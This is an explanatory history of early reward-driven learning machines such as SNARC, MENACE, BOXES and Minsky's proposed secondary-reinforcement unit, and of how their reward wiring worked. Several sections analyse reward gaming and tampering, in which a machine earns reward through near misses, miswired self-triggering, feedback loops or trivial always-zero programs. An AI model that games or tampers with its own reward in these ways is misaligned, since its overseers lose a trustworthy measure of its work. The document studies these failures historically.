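# How early learning machines were wired for reward: SNARC, MENACE and BOXES

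## Reward as a physical adjustment

SNARC, MENACE and BOXES were early learning machines, developed between 1951 and 1968, that learned by trial and error from reward or failure. Marvin Minsky, then a graduate student at Princeton, designed SNARC, a network of artificial nerve cells. The British researcher Donald Michie built MENACE, which played noughts and crosses, and with R. A. Chambers wrote BOXES, which learned to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. SNARC was made of motors and knobs, and MENACE of matchboxes and beads, while BOXES was a computer program.

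In all three machines, a person or mechanism judged the outcome of an action and sent back a signal that changed a stored quantity. That quantity, called a *parameter* here, set how likely the machine was to act the same way again. It could be the position of a knob, a number of beads or a running total. A machine's *reward wiring* is the whole path from an outcome, through its judge, to the change in the parameters. These machines are small enough that a reader can follow the whole path and check at each point what behaviour could earn a good signal without being what the designer wanted.

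### Reward in the psychology of 1950

The idea came from work on animals. In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that opened with a latch, and found that they got out faster over repeated trials. Thorndike saw no need to credit the cats with reasoning. In his account, the door's opening "stamped in" whatever the cat had done just before.

B. F. Skinner controlled the procedure more tightly. He chose a movement that a hungry pigeon could repeat freely, raising its head, and measured the head's height by sighting across the bird at a scale on the far wall. Whenever the head rose above a chosen line, he opened a food tray. Within a minute or two, the bird's head seldom dropped below the line. Skinner called such behaviour *operant* because it operates on the surroundings and has consequences. *Reinforcement* is the delivery of a consequence that makes the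 behaviour more frequent. If the food stops, the behaviour fades, usually much more slowly than it appeared. Psychologists call this *extinction*.

Nothing in this procedure tells the bird what the food is for. Skinner wrote in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) that conditioning presumably depends only on the order of the response and the reinforcement and how close together they occur. Food strengthens the behaviour that came just before it, whether or not that behaviour produced the food. Every machine in this history has some version of the same limitation.

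Skinner measured how often an animal responded. Around 1950 a few psychologists began to write equations for the probability of a response instead. Coufal credits a 1951 paper by Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller with starting the "linear operator" approach to learning. An operator is a rule that takes the old probability and returns a new one. In *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning* (1953), Bush and Mosteller gave each class of event in an experiment its own operator. They applied the model to rats in a T-shaped maze, dogs learning to avoid something unpleasant, and people learning words or choosing between two options. The simplest version has only two classes of event, reward and non-reward. Flood took up this version at the RAND Corporation in *On Stochastic Learning Theory* (1952).

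The encyclopedia article *Models, Mathematical* describes the operator models as "path independent", meaning that the present probability and the events of the present trial are enough to calculate the next probability. The model predicts the same future behavior for two rats that both turn right 70% of the time, even if one improved steadily and the other had a run of luck. A machine that follows this theory is easy to build because it needs one adjustable quantity for each choice and no record of how that quantity reached its present value.

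### Turing's pleasure and pain

Alan Turing had already described several kinds of "unorganised machine" in a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*. These machines would start out more or less random and become useful through training. Some were networks of simple two-state units. Another kind, the P-type, had no neuron-like parts, and its teacher could interfere with it through only two inputs, one for pleasure and one for pain.

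A P-type machine starts with an incomplete table of instructions. When it reaches a situation the table doesn't cover, it chooses an entry at random, marks it as tentative and acts on it. A pain signal cancels all the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal makes them all permanent.

Suppose the machine has filled five gaps by the time the teacher signals pleasure. All five entries become permanent, including any that contributed nothing or did slight harm. This is a crude solution to the problem of *credit assignment*, which is deciding which earlier choices a final outcome should strengthen or weaken. Pain cancels only tentative entries, so it cannot later remove a bad entry that happened to precede a good outcome. By contrast, a Bush–Mosteller operator moves a probability only part of the way towards certainty, and later events can move it back.

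### Minsky's trainer

Minsky's 1961 survey of artificial intelligence set down the general form of such systems. It came ten years after SNARC, so it is not a design document for that machine, but the two have a common origin. In *Building my randomly wired neural network machine*, recorded in 2011, Minsky recalled working in 1949 on a "Skinner based" theory of learning in which little motors would adjust the simulated connections between nerve cells.

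The scheme that Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, laid out has three parts:

- a machine that produces varied behaviour in some environment;
- a *trainer*, human or mechanical, that judges the results;
- a reinforcement operator, which makes some of the machine's behaviour more or less prominent in future.

When a stimulus arrives, the machine makes one of several possible responses and stores a trace of the decisions that led to it. Shortly afterwards, the trainer sends a positive or negative signal, which raises or lowers the machine's tendency to make those decisions again. This adjustment applies only to recent behaviour, so it can select from what the machine has already done but cannot start anything new.

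The trainer "need not know how to solve problems", Minsky wrote. It only has to detect success, failure or relative improvement, so a person who knows nothing of chess strategy could train a chess machine by reporting who won. Minsky allowed for a trainer that watches the machine's stimuli and responses directly, but he thought it more interesting for the trainer to observe only some function of the state of the environment, so that it sees the result but not how the machine got it.

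For the operator itself Minsky borrowed the linear rules of Bush and Mosteller. An animal must turn left or right, and the experimenter wants it to turn right. Let p be the probability that it turns right on this trial, p′ the probability on the next, and θ (theta) a fixed number between 0 and 1. If the animal turns right and receives a reward, then

p′ = θp + (1 − θ).

If it turns right and receives negative reinforcement, then

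p′ = θp.

If θ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, reward raises p to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55, and negative reinforcement lowers it to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Reward therefore moves the probability a tenth of the way towards 1, and negative reinforcement a tenth of the way towards 0. A second reward in a row raises p to 0.595, and after ten in a row it is about 0.83. The steps shrink as p rises. Butler (1961), in *Psychology and Mathematics*, described the same pattern in the related theory of the psychologist W. K. Estes, where each rewarded trial raises p by a constant fraction of 1 − p, the remaining distance to 1.

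The formulas cover only right turns. Minsky pointed out in an aside that reward after a left turn has to lower p, because p is the probability of turning right. He compared the negative signal to extinction and expressly not to punishment, because it makes the recent behaviour less likely and has no other effect.

The value of θ determines how much the machine's older experience counts. Minsky showed that applying the two rules repeatedly produces a weighted average of past signals, with less weight on older ones. With θ = 0.9, a signal from ten trials ago has about 35% of the weight of the latest one. A smaller θ lets the machine adapt faster but makes it more sensitive to chance. With θ = 0.5, a single reward raises p from 0.5 to 0.75.

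These rules do not search for the largest possible reward. Butler describes an experiment in which one response is correct on 75% of trials and the other on 25%. Someone who wanted as many rewards as possible would choose the first response every time. The theory predicts that people will settle at choosing it 75% of the time, and according to Butler they do. Suppose that being wrong on one side counts as reinforcement for the other, and let p be the probability of choosing the first response. With θ = 0.9, three trials in four raise p by a tenth of its distance to 1, and one in four lowers it by a tenth of its own value. The two effects balance at p = 0.75.

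Minsky was unimpressed with this matching behaviour as a strategy, and suggested that a machine could keep the same running estimates but play whichever choice looked best. He doubted gradual, statistical learning schemes in general, and expected them to survive as components of programs "mainly by default". One weakness he saw was that they depend on the trainer. If the trainer can recognise only a complete solution, a machine facing a hard problem may search for a long time without any useful signal. Minsky sketched a way for a machine to reward itself in the meantime when it detects signs that used to accompany real reward, which he called *secondary reinforcement*.

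### Four questions for any reward wiring

Minsky's scheme leaves open what the trainer can observe and where the signal physically runs. For judging what a machine might get away with, those details matter more than the formula does. Four questions bring them out:

1. Who or what judges the outcome?
2. What does the judge send back?
3. What does the signal change inside the machine?
4. Which of these can the machine's own actions reach?

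In Skinner's head-raising experiment, a person judges the height of a pigeon's head against a scale and gives the bird food when its head crosses a line. The bird then raises its head above the line more often. It influences the person's judgment by moving its head, but its actions don't affect the scale, the person's eyesight or the switch that opens the food tray.

A learner must have some influence over its reward, or it would have nothing to learn. Trainers differ in how many ways a learner can earn a reward, and in whether any of those ways bypass the task. A trainer that monitors every movement leaves few ways to bypass the task. If the trainer checks only one feature of the environment, every way of producing that feature earns the same reward.

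### Gaming, tampering and luck

*Signal gaming* means earning a good signal without doing what the designer wanted. *Signal tampering* is signal gaming in which the learner alters the signal or the device that produces it.

In an imaginary maze, an experimenter wants a rat to run to the far end of the right-hand arm, but fits a pressure plate near its entrance to release the food. A rat that steps on the plate and goes no further is gaming the signal. The plate works as built, but it measures something slightly different from what the experimenter intended. A rat that gnaws the cable until a short circuit opens the feeder is tampering with the signal, because the device no longer measures anything.

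Neither case requires cunning, because the reward formula raises the probability of whatever preceded the signal, whether that was a full run or just a foot on the plate. But reward can only strengthen behaviour that has already occurred, so the rat must first step on the plate and stop, or bite the cable, by accident. A machine whose few possible actions include none like these will never game its signal, even if the designer chose the judge badly.

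A learner misled by luck can look much the same from outside, because it behaves oddly and is rewarded steadily. In the best-known example, a 1948 experiment, Skinner reduced pigeons to 75% of their well-fed weight and had a clock present food at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, regardless of what the birds did. Six of the eight developed distinct routines. One turned counter-clockwise about the cage, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads like pendulums. Skinner's explanation was that each bird happened to be doing something when the food arrived, so it did that more often, which made it more likely to be doing the same thing when the food next came. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe this account as a positive feedback loop and contrast it with a rival explanation from J. E. R. Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag.

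Good evidence supports the rival explanation. According to a letter in the Association for Psychological Science's *Letter/Observer Forum*, researchers who repeated the experiment and kept detailed records found that all the pigeons pecked around the time food was due, as pigeons tend to do when they expect it. The individual routines filled the gaps between feedings. So it is doubtful how much of the birds' behaviour came from accidental reward.

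There is no such doubt about a machine that follows the linear rules, because it has no instincts. Suppose a clock rewards it on every trial, whichever way it turns, with θ = 0.9 and p = 0.5 at the start. A first turn to the right raises p to 0.55, and a first turn to the left lowers it to 0.45. The average of p across a large number of such machines stays at 0.5, because at every value of p the expected increase equals the expected decrease. However, each machine drifts until it almost always turns the same way, with the direction determined by chance.

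One can tell luck from gaming by stopping the behaviour and checking whether the reward stops too. If the rat stops touching the plate, it gets no food. In Skinner's cage, the food would have come just as often whatever the pigeon did, so its routine did not earn the food.

In *premature fixation*, a less extreme effect of luck, reward does depend on the action, but the learner settles on an inferior one because it was rewarded early. If right turns are rewarded eight times in ten and left turns five, a few lucky left turns at the start can still lead a fast learner to settle on left. A slower θ or more trials of the neglected action make this less likely. Neither helps with a badly placed pressure plate, where further training only strengthens the habit of stopping at the entrance.

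## SNARC: a motor, forty knobs and a reward button

Minsky designed SNARC in 1949 while he was an undergraduate at Harvard, where the psychologists George Miller and J. C. R. Licklider had given him a basement laboratory. He then moved to Princeton to study mathematics and, as he recalled in 2011, sent Miller a short proposal to build the machine and see how it worked. Miller found a few thousand dollars to fund it. In the summer of 1951 Minsky went back to Boston and built the machine with Dean Edmonds, a Princeton physics student who knew more about electronics than he did.

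SNARC stands for Stochastic Neural-Analog Reinforcement Calculator. *Stochastic* means that chance enters into every step. *Analog* means that the machine held its quantities as electric charges and knob positions rather than as digits. It had 40 units in a rack about the size of a grand piano. The builders connected the units at random, running cables from one unit's output to another's input through a plugboard, a panel of sockets like the one in an old telephone exchange. They used a surplus autopilot from a B-24 bomber for the moving parts.

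### The path of one reward

One of the 40 units survives. In Web of Stories' *Show and tell*, a filmed interview from January 2011, Minsky went through its parts and explained how a reward reached them. An article of May 2019 in The Scientist gives the same sequence and adds that an outside circuit could send the reward in place of a person. The steps are:

1. A signal arrives at a unit. The unit passes it on with a probability that depends on a potentiometer, the part behind the volume knob of a radio. With the knob at zero no signal gets through, and with the knob all the way up every signal does.
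2. If the signal gets through, it charges a capacitor, a component that stores electricity. The charge then drains away through a resistor over a few seconds.
3. Someone watching sees the machine do something they like and presses a button, or an outside circuit sends an equivalent electrical signal.
4. A large motor starts and pulls a chain that runs to all 40 knobs.
5. Between the chain and each knob is a magnetic clutch. It grips only if the unit's capacitor still holds charge.
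6. The knobs with engaged clutches turn up a little, and the rest stay where they are. The more recently a unit fired, the further its knob turns.

The next time a signal reaches one of the adjusted units, it has a better chance of getting through.

The motor and chain carry the same reward to every unit, and the clutch selects which units receive it based only on how long ago each one fired. The person at the button could not make that selection, because nobody watching 40 randomly connected units would know which had helped.

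Minsky called the capacitor the unit's short-term memory and the knob its long-term memory. The knob is the parameter, in the sense used here. It is mechanical, so it keeps its position when the power is off, but the record of which units to credit for that position disappears within seconds.

### Three units and one button press

The published descriptions give no figures for the charge or for the movement of the knobs, so the numbers in this example are invented.

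Suppose the charge decays exponentially, as it does when a capacitor drains through an ordinary resistor. After t seconds the fraction of the charge that remains is

e^(−t/τ),

where τ (tau) is a constant that depends on the two components. With τ = 2 seconds, 61% remains after one second, 37% after two and 5% after six. Suppose also that the clutch needs a tenth of the full charge to grip, and that a knob turns in proportion to the charge, by a tenth of its range when the capacitor is full. Three units start with their knobs at 0.5, and all three have fired before someone presses the button.

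| Unit | Time between firing and button press | Charge left | Knob turns by | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 seconds | 78% | 0.078 | 0.578 |
| B | 2 seconds | 37% | 0.037 | 0.537 |
| C | 6 seconds | 5% | 0 | 0.500 |

Unit C gets nothing, because its charge fell below the clutch's limit after about 4.6 seconds. C may have made the most important choice of the three, such as the correct turn at the first fork in a maze, but the machine has no record of it by the time the reward comes.

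The real clutches may have worked differently. Minsky said only that the amount of movement depended on how long ago the unit fired. If each clutch gripped fully until its unit's charge ran low and then let go, and the motor ran long enough, A's knob would turn about 1.6 times as far as B's, instead of the 2.1 times in the table. The order of the units would be the same.

### Reward for bystanders

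Suppose that B lies on the route to the goal and A lies on a side branch, where a stray signal passed half a second before the button press. A's knob turns twice as far as B's, even though A did nothing useful. The capacitor records that a unit fired and roughly when, but not whether the firing helped. Skinner's pigeons illustrate the same problem.

Repetition partly corrects this because the useful unit, B, fires before every reward. If B fires two seconds before each reward, while A fires half a second before one reward in four, then eight rewards turn B's knob up by 0.29 and A's by 0.16. But because A's knob has also gone up, A now passes more of the signals that reach it and will get a share of the credit for more rewards in future.

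Minsky's description of SNARC includes no step that turns a knob down. If it had none, the machine differed from the Bush–Mosteller rules, in which a reward for turning left automatically lowers the probability of turning right. Each SNARC unit had its own knob, so rewarding one route did not weaken another. If the motor could only turn knobs up, a knob that rose by accident would have stayed up, and after enough rewards every busy unit would have let nearly every signal through. The experimenters could have turned a knob back by hand, but the accounts don't make clear whether the machine could do so automatically.

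Modern research on machines that learn from reward has a name for what the capacitor does. An *eligibility trace* is a temporary quantity attached to a parameter. It jumps when the parameter takes part in an action and then fades. When a reward arrives, the rule is

change in parameter = step size × reward × trace.

In SNARC the trace is the charge on the capacitor. The step size is how far the chain turns a fully charged unit's knob, and the reward is 1 if someone presses the button and 0 otherwise. The main practical difference from many computer programs is that their trace keeps growing when a parameter is used repeatedly, while a capacitor cannot charge beyond the voltage that feeds it. A reward therefore probably turned the knob of a unit that had fired five times in a second only a little further than that of a unit that had fired once.

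An eligibility trace is a partial answer to the credit assignment problem. It limits the reward to recent activity and gives the most credit to the latest. This works well only if good results follow quickly from good choices.

### Learning a maze slowly

Minsky remembered the maze task best. He and Edmonds copied the maze from one built by Claude Shannon, the Bell Labs mathematician who founded information theory. In the Web of Stories interview, Minsky said that SNARC could learn the maze "slowly", and that it learned some things but couldn't learn others, which he didn't name. He also said that after some experiments he decided the theory behind the machine wasn't good enough.

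It is not clear exactly how SNARC ran a maze. In Jeremy Bernstein's 1981 *New Yorker* profile of Minsky, a "rat" is a signal that appears somewhere in the network and has to reach a chosen end point, while lights show observers its position. *The Scientist* gives a similar account but calls it one theory, because the details of how Minsky and Edmonds tracked the output are unclear. Minsky's 2011 remark that "we built a maze" could mean that the maze was a separate piece of apparatus. In each version, the reward came when the rat did well at reaching its goal, and over time the rats made fewer wrong turns.

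Arithmetic suggests why the learning was slow. Suppose a route to the goal passes through five units, each with its knob at 0.5. A signal gets through all five with probability 0.5⁵, or about once in 32 attempts on average. Until that happens, the operator has no success to reward, and the knobs stay where they are. Once rewards have raised the five knobs to 0.7, the signal gets through about once in six attempts, and at 0.9 it gets through 59% of the time. Most of the waiting comes at the beginning. For a route of ten units, the first success would take about a thousand attempts on average.

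The draining capacitors add a second difficulty. Suppose the signal takes one second per unit, and the button press comes one second after the last of the five units fires. With the decay used above, the charges from the last unit back to the first are 61%, 37%, 22%, 14% and 8%. At 8%, the first unit's clutch doesn't grip, so the start of the route never improves, however often the rat succeeds. A faster signal or a slower drain would fix this, but a slower drain would also leave charge on more units that didn't contribute to the success, and the button would reward those too.

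In The Scientist's account, the rats start from random places in the network, which would have helped them learn. A rat that starts two units from the goal gets through once in four attempts, so the operator can soon strengthen the last part of the route. That makes the finish easier for rats that start further back. None of the accounts gives this as Minsky and Edmonds's reason for using random starts.

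### Several rats at once

Minsky told Bernstein that, to the builders' surprise, an accident in the electronic design allowed two or three rats in the maze at once. The rats affected one another, and if one found a good path, the others tended to follow it. "We sort of quit science for a while to watch the machine," he said, in a passage that The Scientist also quotes.

The rats could not detect each other, but they shared the knobs, which is enough to explain what Minsky saw. When one rat reached the goal, the reward turned up the knobs along its path, making later signals to those units more likely to get through. An observer watching the lights would see a second rat take the route the first had just taken.

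The Scientist reports that running several rats made the system learn faster. This is plausible, because more rats have more chances to succeed. In the five-unit example, the chance that at least one of three independent rats gets through is 9%, against 3% for a single rat. But more rats also make the reward less accurate. If each of three rats has passed through four different units in the last few seconds and one of them reaches the goal, the button turns up 12 knobs. Eight of those belong to the other two rats, whose latest moves are strengthened even if they led to a dead end.

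The machine also kept working when parts of it broke. It had nearly 300 vacuum tubes, by Minsky's estimate in 1981, and thousands of soldered joints, so something was usually wrong. Minsky doubted that its builders ever fixed every fault. He credited the random wiring with keeping the machine working, since one dead unit among many made little difference.

The reward circuit probably helped too. A dead unit passes no signals, so no rat reaches the goal through it, and rewards strengthen the routes around it. Some other faults, such as a clutch stuck engaged, would have been harder to notice. The clutch's knob would turn on every reward, whatever the unit had done, but the rats might still have learned the maze, a little more slowly, and nobody watching the lights would have had a reason to check that clutch. A machine that tolerates broken parts also tolerates mistakes in its reward wiring,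 so success in the maze does not prove that the rewards went to the right places.

### Shannon's machine and its loop

Shannon's own maze solver learned a maze without anything like SNARC's reward. He demonstrated it in March 1951 at a conference on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Two motors moved a sensing finger through a five-by-five grid of squares with movable walls. A later version, shown in 1952, used a magnetic mouse called Theseus. Minsky said that Shannon's device worked by relays (electrically operated switches) and had no nervous system.

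For each square, the machine stored only the direction in which the finger had last left it. While exploring, the finger tried one side of a square after another until it found an opening, and each exit overwrote the direction stored for that square. When the finger touched a contact at the goal, the machine stopped. On the next run, it followed the stored directions.

The stored directions leave out the dead ends and detours of the first run without any calculation. Suppose the finger left square X for the last time on move 12 and entered square Y. It must then have left Y for the last time on move 13 or later. So someone who follows the stored directions always moves to a square with a later final exit, never returns to an earlier square, and must end up at the goal.

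The relays store a direction on every exit, whether or not the finger ever finds the goal. Touching the goal contact makes the machine start using these directions but does not affect which ones it uses. No action becomes gradually more likely, and the Bush–Mosteller formulas do not apply because there are no probabilities to adjust. One successful run is enough, whereas SNARC needed many.

The property fails when someone moves the walls. A new wall may block the finger's stored direction, so it has to leave the square by another side. If the neighbouring square's old direction leads back to the wall, the finger goes round in a circle, and with fixed directions and walls it would do so forever. Shannon added a counter to stop this. After 24 moves by stored directions without reaching the goal, the machine dropped them and went back to exploring. In a maze of 25 squares, the longest route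 that never repeats a square is 24 moves, so a finger that needs more must have gone round in a circle. In a loop of four squares, it would go round six times before breaking out.

The machine loops because its memory matches a maze that no longer exists. This isn't signal gaming, because the finger never touches the goal contact and the machine gets no reward. The counter works because it checks directly for a lack of success, whatever the cause.

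SNARC's random wiring would probably have linked some units in rings, and a signal could travel round them. In a ring of four units that each pass the signal on with probability 0.5, it completes a lap only 6% of the time. But a circulating signal keeps all four capacitors charged, so any reward that arrives meanwhile, perhaps for another rat, turns up all four knobs. At 0.9 the signal completes a lap about two times in three, and at 0.98 more than nine times in ten. The ring becomes steadily more like Shannon's loop, and no account of SNARC mentions a counter to break it. No one reports seeing such a ring either, but the possibility follows from the circuit as Minsky described it.

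### What survives of SNARC

Very little of this can be checked against the machine, because only the single unit and some photographs are left. Minsky said in *Learning machine theories after SNARC* that he had lent the machine to some students at Dartmouth College. About ten years later he thought of collecting it to see if it still worked, but nobody could find it.

The written record from the time consists of two documents. One is *A Neural-Analogue Calculator Based upon a Probability Model of Reinforcement*, a report dated 8 January 1952 that Harvard's psychological laboratories issued and no journal published. In *Selected Publications of Marvin Minsky*, Minsky wrote that it describes the hardware of a machine that, when rewarded, makes recently used pathways easier to use. The other is Minsky's 1954 Princeton thesis, *Theory of neural-analog reinforcement systems and its application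 to the brain-model problem*. The thesis uses "SNARC" for a single unit and calls the machine a collection of SNARCs, but later writers used the name for the whole machine.

The thesis was hard to find for decades, but a university library put a scan online in 2020. Minsky (2011), in *My PhD thesis on learning machines*, put its length at 300 or 400 pages and said he no longer remembered clearly what was in it. He thought nobody had followed up its ideas. His list of publications describes the thesis as theories and theorems about learning in neural networks, with no mention of experiments. Much of the thesis concerns more ambitious designs than the 1951 machine.

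Everything else comes from memory. Bernstein interviewed Minsky about 30 years after the event, and the filmed interviews came 60 years after it. The two accounts agree on the important parts of the design but disagree about who paid for it. Minsky named the Air Force Office of Scientific Research in 2011, but the 1981 profile names the Office of Naval Research. Miller arranged the grant, so Minsky may never have dealt with the funder.

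Later histories add errors. *A brief history of AI* (2021) describes two Harvard undergraduates building SNARC in the summer of 1950 with 3,000 vacuum tubes. That would be 75 tubes for each of the forty units, but the surviving unit has six. Forty units with six tubes each would have 240, which fits Minsky's "nearly 300" if the rest of the equipment is included, so 3,000 probably has an extra zero. History of Information's *Marvin Minsky's SNARC, Possibly the First Artificial Self-Learning Machine* dates the machine to January 1952, which is the date of the report. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, cites Minsky's analog network under 1954, the date of the thesis. The summer of 1951 has the best support because both Minsky's recollection and The Scientist's account give that date, although Minsky first said 1952 in the interview and then corrected himself.

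The bigger gap for this question is in the results. The interviews contain no learning curve, no count of trials and no list of the tasks that SNARC failed. Nobody reports that the machine ever earned a reward in an unwanted way, but records this sparse couldn't be expected to include such a report. The reward circuit is better documented, since Minsky explained it with the actual components in his hands. What follows is therefore reasoning from the circuit.

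### What SNARC could exploit

The machine's most obvious weakness was that it also rewarded units that had been active by coincidence and hadn't helped the rats reach the goal. An experimenter could have identified these units by turning down one knob at a time and checking whether the rats still reached the goal. With 40 units this would have been tedious but possible, though there is no record that anyone tried it.

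The operator was another weakness. Minsky described the person as pressing the button when something happened that they liked, so the reward depended on a person's attention and reaction time as well as on the maze. Suppose the operator always presses one second after the rat arrives. With the decay used above, the unit that moved the rat to the goal has 61% of its charge left, while a unit that fires a tenth of a second before the press, when the run is already over, has 95%. The largest adjustment goes to whatever the network does just after succeeding. Because the delay is the same every time, further training strengthens this useless activity along with the route.

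An operator's taste would have had similar effects. The lights showed where a rat was, and a person might easily press the button for an exciting near miss or for movement that looked purposeful. Rats that regularly stopped just short of the goal would then have earned rewards, and the knobs would have moved to produce more near misses. This would be signal gaming, which doesn't require the machine to have any information about the operator.

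Replacing the person with an outside circuit removes the delay and the changing taste, but also the person's judgement. A contact at the end of the maze closes for any signal that arrives, even one that skipped the maze through a wiring fault. An operator watching the lights might notice that a rat had jumped from one side to the other and withhold the reward. The contact would trigger the reward every time, and the faulty route, being shorter, would be the quickest to learn.

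SNARC could not tamper with the reward signal. Its units could only light lamps and send signals to other units, so firing could not press the button or hold it down. A unit also could not start the motor. Its clutch could engage only after it fired, and only firing again could keep its capacitor from draining. The machine could influence the operator's use of the button only through what the operator saw.

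The layout of the cables provided this protection, and one misplaced cable could have removed it. If someone had connected a unit's output to the line that started the motor, the unit would have triggered a reward each time it fired. Its capacitor would have been the fullest of the 40 because it had fired most recently, so its own knob would have turned the furthest.

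## Machines that produce their own reward signal

In his 1961 survey, Minsky proposed letting a learning machine trigger its own reward on purpose, as a miswired SNARC unit could have done by accident. With this secondary reinforcement, the machine would not have to wait for a trainer who recognises only a finished solution, an advantage that matters most on hard problems.

Suppose every setting of a machine's parameters is a point on a map, and the height of the ground shows how well the machine performs there. On a smooth hill, the machine can climb by making small changes and keeping the ones that help. Minsky thought difficult problems usually look more like a plateau, where a small change makes either no difference or a very large one. He called this the "mesa phenomenon". On flat ground, small steps give the machine almost no information about which way to go.

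On the ten-unit route through SNARC, for example, an extra reward at the halfway point would cut the average number of attempts needed to earn the first reward from about a thousand to about 32.

### A unit that learns what reward looks like

Minsky added a device called U between the trainer and the machine. The trainer's signals pass through U, which also receives signals from the environment. U learns which environmental signals tend to accompany reward. When it later detects one of them, it sends the machine its own reward signal, even if the trainer has sent nothing.

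U learns by association, not by reward, like the dogs of the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, which began to salivate at a sound that had regularly come before food. The sign it learns to respond to could be abstract, such as a word of encouragement. Minsky suggested that if the early problems are a fair sample of the later ones, the machine should eventually be able to work without the trainer.

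The 1961 paper does not describe the conditioning process inside U, so the rule in this example is invented. In a maze, a bell rings just before the goal. U stores a number for the bell, starting at 0, and issues a reward of that size whenever the bell rings. The number then moves a tenth of the way towards 1 if the trainer's reward follows, or a tenth of the way towards 0 if it doesn't. After ten rewarded runs the number is about 0.65, so just reaching the bell now brings a substantial reward.

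A lamp placed earlier on the route would be too far from the goal for the trainer's reward to strengthen it. Minsky drew an optional extra channel, Z_U, through which U's own rewards can acquire further associations. With this channel, the reward of 0.65 at the bell counts as reinforcement for the lamp. After ten more runs, with the bell's number held steady, the lamp's number reaches about 0.42. The machine now has a chain of rewarded steps leading to the goal, and could in principle work through a long series of subproblems in the same way.

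### The feedback loop and the drift

The same channel lets a sign strengthen itself. Suppose the lamp stays lit for a long time. At each moment U detects it and issues a reward, which then counts as one more reward that followed the lamp. Let w be the lamp's number, r the trainer's reward, and g the share of U's own reward that feeds back. With the invented rule, the next value is

w′ = w + 0.1(r + gw − w).

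If the trainer stops, r is 0 and everything depends on g:

- At g = 0.9, w shrinks by 1% at each step and falls to about 37% of its starting value after 100 steps.
- At g = 1, w stays where it is forever, although the trainer has stopped rewarding anything.
- At g = 1.1, w grows by 1% at each step and is 2.7 times as large after 100.

Minsky warned that "something must be done to stabilize the system" against this loop, but did not say what. In the example, keeping g below 1 would be enough, though this would also weaken each link in a chain, so signs far from the goal would receive very little reinforcement. Minsky called the stabilisation problem profound and suggested it might explain why experimenters found it so hard to demonstrate long chains of secondary reinforcement in lower animals.

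His other warning was that "the values of the system may drift" to a "nonadaptive" condition, which can happen without runaway growth. If someone moves the bell to a dead end, U keeps rewarding the machine for going there. If a trainer is still present, the bell's number falls because the bell now rings without the trainer's reward, but an autonomous machine has no trainer to correct it this way.

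Even an attentive trainer may not help much, since U is most useful on problems where the trainer stays silent for a long time. The silence could mean that the bell no longer leads to the goal, or that the machine has not reached it yet. U gives up useful signs too early if it treats silence as evidence against the bell, but keeps useless ones if it ignores silence.

U changes the answer to the last of the four questions about reward wiring, which is what the machine's own actions can affect. SNARC's rats could influence only what the operator saw. A machine with U can get reward by producing any sign that U has learned to associate with reward, so going to the dead end to ring the bell is signal gaming. Adding the channel Z_U brings this close to signal tampering, because the rewards the machine gets also alter the device that issues them.

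There is no sign that anyone built U. It is a box in a diagram in the 1961 paper, and no account of SNARC includes anything like it. In 2011 Minsky recalled that after SNARC he turned to theories of a smarter machine that would predict what would happen and compare the predictions. The two warnings were therefore Minsky's expectations, not reports of a machine that had gone wrong.

### Credit for a million decisions

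More frequent rewards would also help with credit assignment, because each reward would follow fewer decisions. SNARC's capacitors handled credit assignment only by favouring whatever had happened most recently. Minsky illustrated the general problem with games such as chess, where a player makes a vast number of internal decisions before learning whether they led to a win.

He quoted Allen Newell, a pioneer of chess programs, who doubted that "win, lose, or draw" held enough information for a machine to learn anything in the time available. A result with three possible values carries at most about 1.6 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Newell proposed dividing the game into goals and subgoals. When the program achieves a goal, it strengthens the rules that proposed the subgoals leading to it, so it can learn many times in one game.

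Minsky asked whether, if a win depends on a million decisions, each decision could receive a millionth of the credit. He answered that this works in machines whose connections contribute more or less independently, but that such machines are correspondingly weak at solving problems. When decisions depend on one another, learning in steps small enough to be reliable would take an enormous amount of time. He wanted success defined locally, and a graded series of problems, each preparing the machine for the next.

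His example of failure was a learner that tried to write computer programs. The mathematician R. M. Friedberg published the first results in 1958. The Harvard Crimson reported that January that the experiment used an IBM 704 to simulate an imaginary computer called Herman, with a "teacher" and a "learner" attached. The learner had to fill 64 memory locations with instructions to make a program that did a very simple task, such as computing the AND of two bits (1 if both are 1, otherwise 0). It ran one program after another, and for each location came to favour the instruction that had most often been present when a program succeeded.

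The newspaper reported that the computer "learned" from experience, and Friedberg described the success as limited. The learner solved some problems, but according to Minsky it took about 1,000 times as long as writing completely random programs and testing each one.

Scoring instructions individually can fail even in a program with only two. Suppose each location can hold X or Y, and the program works only if both hold the same one. Across many random trials, X in the first location succeeds half the time, and so does Y. The individual scores therefore contain no information, although the results for each pair would make the answer obvious. Minsky concluded that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together. He also blamed the mesa phenomenon, because the learner changed one instruction at a time and so stayed close to programs that had already failed.

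The task may also have offered an easy way to earn good signals. If the teacher tested one random pair of bits at a time, a program that always wrote 0 would have passed three times out of four without computing anything, and its instructions would have built up excellent scores.

In *A Learning Machine* (1959), Friedberg, Dunham and North revised the learner, compared it with machines that lacked the scoring mechanism, and concluded that grading individual instructions can aid learning. Minsky disagreed, because the revised learner still did slightly worse than chance, and he thought each improvement had helped only by making the search more random. They were comparing the learner with machines without scoring, while he was comparing it with chance. Scoring could well have helped a machine that changed its program in small steps, even if a machine that started afresh each time would have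 done better than that machine with or without scoring. Chance is the more relevant comparison for anyone who wants to solve the problem. The clearest success in the 1959 paper came from dividing problems into parts and solving them in order, which, as Minsky pointed out, used no reinforcement.

### Samuel's checkers program

Minsky also suggested applying U to predicted results, so that a machine could judge an action before taking it. The machine would reward its predictor for accurate forecasts, with perhaps a bonus for novel ones. He regarded Arthur Samuel's existing checkers (draughts) program as a simple example of this idea.

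Samuel had worked on learning programs for games in his spare time for some years, and had shown a version on television in February 1956. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes how the program played on an IBM 704. It usually looked at least three moves ahead, and further when captures were pending. It scored the position at the end of each sequence of moves with a weighted sum of features such as mobility and control of the centre. It then worked backwards, assuming that the program would always choose the highest score and the opponent the lowest, to calculate a *backed-up score* for the position on the board.

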